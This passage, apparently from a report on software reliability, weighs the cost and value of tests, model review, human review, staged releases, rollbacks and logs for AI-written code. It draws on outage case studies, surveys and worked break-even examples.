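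Small businesses can't learn much this way. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a year would send about 100 of them to the new code, so collecting the same evidence would take 30 years. The shop owner would do better to hold every refund for a day and check the list before sending the money.

A staged release also misses errors that appear only under unusual conditions. The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 started with an update that had reached the company's gateway servers in July. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The tests had concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

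Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then began to fail too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were down. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026).

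The release system can also contain errors. Microsoft normally sends updates through a series of "rings", beginning with one that holds no customer data. In 2020 a bug in that system sent an update to every ring at once, as TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Krentsel and colleagues advise running new code on a copy of live traffic. Software can then record every difference between the new code's output and the old version's. For example, if a change should affect only refunds on partly shipped orders, a different refund on any other order is probably an error.

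The comparison can't show whether the new amount for a partly shipped order is right, because that amount was supposed to change. It also misses mistakes that both versions share, and it can't check a new feature, which has no old version to compare against. The test copy must not send real money, so it needs a stand-in for the payment service and won't reveal faults in the real connection.

Once a small group is using the new version, software can compare that group with everyone else. If 1% of requests normally fail, about ten failures are expected in the first 1,000 requests, so 20 would be a clear warning, while 11 could easily be chance. A request that issues the wrong refund doesn't register as failed, so the builder should also track quantities such as the average refund.

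### Reversing a change

Turning off a feature flag or reinstalling the previous version stops further harm within minutes, if somebody has noticed the error and the old version still works with the current data. Neither step recovers lost money, unsends emails or retrieves customers' addresses from whoever copied them, though the owner can replace a leaked password.

Reversing a change also gets harder as it ages, because later work builds on it. Microsoft said its usual ways of undoing a change could not quickly remove the July defect. Its engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as they came back online.

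Restoring a database also discards everything recorded after the backup. The problem is worse when a bug goes unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. If a bug records refunds wrongly for six weeks and the shop keeps backups for 30 days, every backup contains wrong records. If the shop stores the original events, such as payments and cancellations, separately from the totals calculated from them, a corrected program can recalculate the totals. A nightly comparison with the payment service's records would usually expose the problem within a day.

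Deletions need a delay, such as Railway's 48 hours. For a database column, developers can first change the program to stop using it, then delete the column some weeks later if nothing has broken.

### Logs that lead back to the request

When the owner finds one wrong refund, she needs to know who else received one. If each refund's record includes the version of the program that calculated it, a developer can list every refund from that version. The version should link to its pull request, and the pull request to the agent's session, which should include the user's request, the model used and its instructions. The developer can then see whether the agent misread the request or the request was incomplete.

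SaaStr wants platforms to log every action an agent takes. How long they keep the logs matters too. Microsoft's defect lay dormant for more than three months, so Claude Code's default retention period of 30 days would be far too short in a similar case involving an agent.

Logs alone don't prevent anything, and they can leak any passwords or customer details that the program writes to them. They also need to be stored where the agent can't delete them.

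### Surveys and the November 2026 outages

Several surveys link AI coding tools to outages. In *AI code causes real world production outages*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They worked at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

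The survey question covers only whether there was at least one such incident, and large companies have many incidents. If a company has ten in six months and AI wrote 15% of its changes, the chance that at least one incident involved AI would be $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, even if AI changes were exactly as risky as human ones. The survey also relies on managers' judgement of what caused each incident. Its finding that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it is more worrying, although managers estimated that figure too.

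*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites Google's DORA research for 2025, which associated AI adoption with faster delivery and less stable software. It also cites a study of about 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. That study found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily. Neither result shows that AI was the cause, since teams that adopt AI heavily may also be changing their products faster.

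Woodruff believes that unreviewed AI code is a growing danger, but concedes that nobody can point to an outage that AI-written code caused. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused its retail outages in March 2026. It says that in one case an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Companies have reasons to play down such causes, so the lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring.

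In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, US flights, large banks and an internal system at the National Security Agency within about a week. Microsoft said its own outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports. When it made that statement, the company blamed a faulty network upgrade, but it soon attributed the outage to the July defect instead.

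Specialists pointed to hurried software fixes as a likely cause of recent tech outages. AI tools now find security flaws very quickly, and companies rush to fix them before attackers can use them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed fixes. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) describes emergency fixes that go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, but adds that the causes of the outages remain unclear. The US director of national intelligence had seen no sign that the outages were related.

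Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Across the industry, researchers disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them. A company can rush out fixes for the flaws attackers are using and release most other fixes in stages. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can exploit a flaw once it is public.

### Error budgets

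An error budget is the amount of failure a team agrees in advance to accept. If the target is that 99.9% of requests succeed and the service handles a million a month, the budget is 1,000 failures a month. The team releases changes as usual until the budget runs out. It then releases only repairs and better safeguards until the service is back within its target.

The error budget limits how far coding agents can speed up releases. If each release causes 40 failures on average, a budget of 1,000 failures a month allows 25 releases. A team that wants 50 has to halve the failures per release, for example by improving its checks or releasing to a smaller group of users first. The size of the budget should depend on how much harm an escaped error does.

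An error budget counts only the failures that somebody measures, so wrong refunds need their own count. A leaked order is more serious than a page that fails to load, so the budget for leaks and deleted data should be zero. A single case then stops similar changes until someone has closed the gap. A monthly budget also doesn't suit rare disasters. A 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and Microsoft's outage used up 33 months' worth. Urgent security fixes have to go out even when no budget is left, but the team should still count the failures they cause.

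### Learning from escaped errors

For each error that gets through, developers should first write a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. For Microsoft, that means load tests on machines with many cores. Developers should then search for the same mistake elsewhere, since the agent may have repeated it on other pages.

Adding a line to the agent's instructions is the easiest response but also the weakest. If a permission or a deletion delay can enforce the rule, the builder should use that instead. Railway could have done so before PocketOS lost its data. In a support thread, *Postgres volume lost* (2026), another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that deletions requested by programs were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway extended the window after PocketOS's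 loss.

Recording which check should have caught each error also helps. If 30 of 50 errors that got through come from requirements that nobody stated, more tests written from the same requests will help little, and the system should ask users more questions. These records include only the errors that somebody noticed, so experts should keep reading a random sample of released code. A "this amount is wrong" button on the refund page, which saves the order and the program version with the complaint, would let the shop owner's customers report errors in a form that a developer can turn into a test.

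## Whether the extra checking is worth its cost

A builder can't pay for every safeguard, and each one leaves fewer errors for the next to catch. The value of another check therefore depends on the checks already in place.

### What a series of checks leaves

In this invented example, an agent writes 1,000 changes, and 150 of them are wrong. Each change goes through automatic tests, then a review by a second model, then a review by a person. The agent repairs every error that a check catches, so all 1,000 changes reach the next check.

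| Check | Errors reaching it | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 150 | 70% | 45 |
| Model review | 45 | 50% | 22.5 |
| Human review | 22.5 | 40% | 13.5 |

The number of escaped errors is a product of the shares that each check misses:

$$1000 \times 0.15 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 13.5$$

Halving any one factor halves the rate at which errors reach users. The builder could halve the generation error rate, improve the tests until they catch 85% of errors instead of 70%, or help the human reviewer catch 70% instead of 40%. Improving the tests is usually the most realistic option, since the reviewer is probably already short of time.

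The 50% and 40% are shares of the errors that got past the earlier checks, which are harder to spot. If the two reviews tend to miss what the tests miss, and so catch only 25% and 20% of these errors, 27 escape instead of 13.5. A builder who measures a reviewer on ordinary errors, including those the tests would have caught, will overestimate what the reviewer adds.

### When another check pays for itself

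Let $q$ be the share of changes that are still wrong when they reach the check, $d$ the share of those that the check catches, and $H$ the cost of an escaped error, beyond what it would have cost to fix before release. On average the check then saves $qdH$ per change. If $c$ is the cost of running it on one change and $A$ is the average cost per change of dealing with its false alarms, it pays when

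$$c < qdH - A$$

When changes reach the model review, 4.5% are still wrong, and the review catches half of those. If an escaped error costs $2,000, the review saves an average of $45 per change. If it also rejects 6% of correct changes, and each false alarm takes someone half an hour at $100 an hour, the false alarms cost about $3 per change. The review is then worth running if it costs less than about $42 per change.

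The result depends mostly on the cost of an escaped error. The table gives the saving per change, before false alarms, for three kinds of software:

| Check | Prototype ($5 per error) | Business software ($2,000) | Payment system ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $0.53 | $210 | $5,250 |
| Model review | $0.11 | $45 | $1,125 |
| Human review | $0.05 | $18 | $450 |

A person could spend four and a half hours checking each change to the payment system and still break even. The limit is 11 minutes for the business software and less than two seconds for the prototype. Even a free model review would lose money on the prototype if each false alarm wasted $3 of the user's time, because the false alarms would cost $0.17 per change, more than the review would save.

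The value of a check also depends on which checks run before it. Without the model review, the human review of the business software would save $36 per change instead of $18. A cheap check can therefore make a later, more expensive one not worth its cost. A half-hour human review costs $50, so in this example it is worthwhile only when an escaped error costs more than about $5,600. A team could also reserve human review for changes that are more likely than average to be wrong, or that involve money or personal data.

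Rare disasters can make up most of the average cost of an escaped error. If one escaped error in 500 costs $1 million and the others cost nothing, the average is $2,000. At 13.5 escaped errors per 1,000 changes, such a disaster would occur about once every 37,000 changes, so a team could work for years without one and conclude that its errors are harmless. A small business that could not survive the loss should spend more on checking than the average cost alone would justify.

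### What checking costs in practice

Computing is now a minor part of the cost of a simple model review. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All the changes had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could read the project and run code, and each reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. Four of the nine combinations show the pattern:

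| Model and effort | Cost per review | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | $0.044 | 18 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | $0.095 | 29 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Opus 5.5, high | $0.120 | 30 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | $0.008 | 27 of 55 | 4 of 35 |

Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional error caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. Both increases are well worth the money if an escaped error costs $2,000. If each false alarm takes half an hour to deal with, review at medium effort would cost about $2.70 per change in false alarms and $0.09 in computing. With 4.5% of changes wrong, the whole review would pay for itself if an escaped error cost more than about $120.

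The detection rate of about half is less certain than the price. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may check for behaviour that the problem report did not require. An AI model used to classify the cases judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six, and Opus at medium effort caught five of those. Opus had also memorised many of Django's official fixes, and it accepted wrong changes more often for those problems. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses a model to review every change before it is merged.

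A more thorough review costs about 200 times as much. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents look for different kinds of error and then test their findings against the code. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, which is still less than $45. But a team can have it run again each time the author updates the pull request, and three runs would cost about $60. The later runs are worth less because the first has already found the easier errors.

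According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced Code Review, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures don't include the share of errors that the service catches, which a buyer would need to apply the break-even rule.

The cost of checking also varies with the quality of the code. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had five agents review and repair 465 pull requests, and repeated this with three models. Each extra point on CodeHealth, a ten-point quality score, was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. That adds up to 22% to 35% fewer tokens for typical healthy code than for typical unhealthy code. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted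 for file size, so the extra cost may come from long files. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the score.

Human time costs much more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies before and after they adopted coding agents. The agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports from Chen and Stratton's November update that the time from submission to approval rose by 56% and companies' labour on review rose by 43%, while their labour on coding fell by 23%.

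Testing also takes time. In a survey by LocalStack, which sells test environments, 42% of respondents waited more than ten minutes for each update to reach staging, a copy of the live system used for testing (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development*). In the same survey, 97% had seen failures in production that staging could not reliably catch, such as network faults and differing resource limits. Ten minutes of a programmer's time costs about $17 at $100 an hour. An agent can wait at almost no cost, so slow tests are easier to justify when an agent is waiting instead of a programmer.

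### The case for error-minimising design

Agents can increase the amount of code much faster than a company can add reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technical chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

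Other companies report the same strain. At Meta, the typical change more than doubled in length within a year, while each developer made 51% more changes (Houck, 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*). In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders sponsored by CodeRabbit, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

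If the volume in the worked example doubles to 2,000 changes and the rushed human reviewer catches 20% of errors instead of 40%, 36 errors escape instead of 13.5. To get back to 13.5 without more reviewers, the builder would have to cut the generation error rate from 15% to about 5.6%, or improve the tests or the model review by an equivalent amount. Adding a model reviewer may not be enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which those who used AI for review did not have less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

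The person who requests a change saves the time of writing it, but someone else usually has to spend time reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), based on a survey of 239 practitioners, describes this as a change in the bargain between authors and reviewers. An author who can send ten changes in an afternoon has little reason to check each one first unless the system requires the author or the agent to do so.

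Many users have no one to review the code. The shop owner in the worked example lacks this last check, so 22.5 errors per 1,000 changes reach her customers. At $2,000 each, they cost her $45 per change. Hiring a programmer to review each change would cost $50 and prevent only $18 of that loss, so it isn't worth it for her. The company that makes her coding tool can spread the cost of checking across many shops. If it spends $10,000 on a test for pages that show customers other people's orders and runs it for 5,000 shops, the test costs $2 per shop.

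The strongest reason for extra checking is that errors also harm people who never chose the risk. Suppose an average escaped error in the shop's code costs the owner $500 in apologies and lost sales, and costs her customers $8,000 in fraud and wasted time. A $20 model review looks like a waste to the owner because it saves her only $11 per change, but it saves $191 when her customers' losses are included. Neither she nor the maker of her coding tool bears most of the harm, so both will tend to check too little. Security therefore needs a minimum standard that a user in a hurry can't switch off.

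### If better models make the checks unnecessary

Errors on a fixed task are falling fast. If the generation error rate in the example dropped from 15% to 1.5%, the model review would save $4.50 per change instead of $45, and the human review would save $1.80. A $20 review would no longer be worth its cost for ordinary business software. An expensive check might not stay useful long enough to recover its cost. Suppose a check costs $100,000 to build and saves $10 on each of 10,000 changes a year. At a constant error rate it pays for itself in a year, but if errors fall fourfold every year, its total savings will never exceed about $72,000.

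Daily work shows signs of such progress. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), based on more than 22 million runs of automatic checks from August 2026, reports that the success rate on projects' main versions has recovered from a five-year low and that developers repair broken main versions sooner.

But companies are using better models to attempt more and harder work. In the same data, 40% more unfinished lines of work are active on a typical day than early in the year. If the error rate falls to a third but the number of changes triples, as it did at He and colleagues' company, as many errors reach the checks as before. Better models also catch a larger share of errors when they review code, which keeps model review worthwhile for longer.

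The objection to extra checking is right for routine, well-specified tasks. A team that measures a very low error rate on such tasks should drop human review and be wary of any check that would take years to recover its cost. Limits on permissions and the ability to restore data remain worthwhile for longer, because they cost little and don't depend on which errors a model makes.

### If shipping and fixing is cheaper

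Delay costs money too. If a new feature would earn $100 a day, holding it for a day for a review that saves $45 loses money overall. If users report an error within minutes and an agent repairs it for $20, even a free human review saves only $0.18 per change.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that let few checks block a merge. Over five months, its agents wrote about a million lines of code, with none written by hand. The team, which began with three engineers, merged about 1,500 pull requests, and people could review them but didn't have to. Lopopolo's reason for having so few blocking checks is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can examine.

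The team had plenty of checks, though. Agents reviewed one another's changes until every reviewer approved them, and automatic rules enforced the program's structure. Until they automated the work, the engineers also spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code. The product was an internal OpenAI test version with hundreds of users, and Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible where agents produce less.

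Shipping code and fixing it later works when somebody notices an error quickly and can undo its effects. A misplaced button on an internal tool meets both conditions. A refund rule that overpays customers may go unnoticed for a month, and a leaked address can't be taken back. Osmani (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Agentic Code Review* between people who program alone and only for themselves and teams that maintain an old application. For prototypes and most internal tools, the objection is right, and heavy checking wastes money.

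Even a payment company can use this approach for part of its work, such as the layout of its help pages. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify adjusted its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse changes in response to the higher volume of code changes.

### If human code is just as faulty

People have always released faulty software, and merged AI code does not seem to cause more trouble than merged human code. The break-even rule depends on how likely a change is to be wrong, not on who wrote it. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed works at a company that now requires senior approval for all AI-generated code, after such code caused outages. That policy makes sense only if AI changes there are wrong more often than human ones, or do more harm when they are.

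At the company that He and colleagues studied, substantive human review fell by nearly half while the number of changes tripled, yet the share of reverts did not rise. This challenges the view that human review is indispensable, but automated review spread from 19% to 84% of pull requests in the same period and may have made up for the loss.

However, the revert rate can look flat even when review catches fewer errors. Suppose, as in the worked example, that 22.5 errors per 1,000 changes reach the human reviewers and that a substantive review catches 40% of them. Reviewing 39% of changes catches 3.5 errors, and reviewing 21% catches 1.9. The difference of 1.6 errors per 1,000 changes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the revert rate. The flat rate does make it unlikely that the drop in review let through a large number of errors.

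Studies covering many companies differ on whether bugs increase with AI use. In the November update of Chen and Stratton's study, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after companies adopted agents. Faros AI, however, found 54% more bugs per developer in teams with heavier AI use, and 31% more pull requests merged without review, according to Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026). Bugs may have stayed level where companies put more labour into review and risen where they let more code through unread, but neither study tested this explanation.

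The objection is a good argument against stricter rules for code just because AI wrote it, but a poor one against checking, since an error does a customer the same harm whoever wrote the code. Human programmers also wrote code more slowly, which limited the damage from their errors.

### If AI removes more errors than it adds

Agents can also review old code that nobody has time to read. While examining a change to TrueNAS, software for storage servers, Anthropic's AI reviewer found an older bug in adjacent code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every synchronisation. At nine cents per review, a company could afford to check every file it owns. If agents fix more old errors than they introduce, a company that generates a lot of code could still end up with more reliable software.

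A model reviewing code has to find an error and also decide that it matters. Of the 290 reviews in which Shen and colleagues' models accepted a wrong change, 111 described the tested defect in their comments. Some of those 111 verdicts may be right, since the problem report did not always require the tested behaviour. Review is also limited when the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. In a survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations have agents review code that those agents wrote.

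Cheap model review is a reason to check more, because it lowers the cost in the break-even rule. The objection is, however, a reason not to spend the whole budget on new changes. After one model review of the 1,000 changes in the example, 22.5 errors remain, and a second review by a similar model might catch a quarter of them, or about six. If no model has reviewed the company's old files and 3% of them contain an error, a first review of 1,000 old files that catches half of the errors would find 15. Old errors that nobody has noticed may do less harm on average, but security flaws are an exception, because attackers can use the same tools to look for them.
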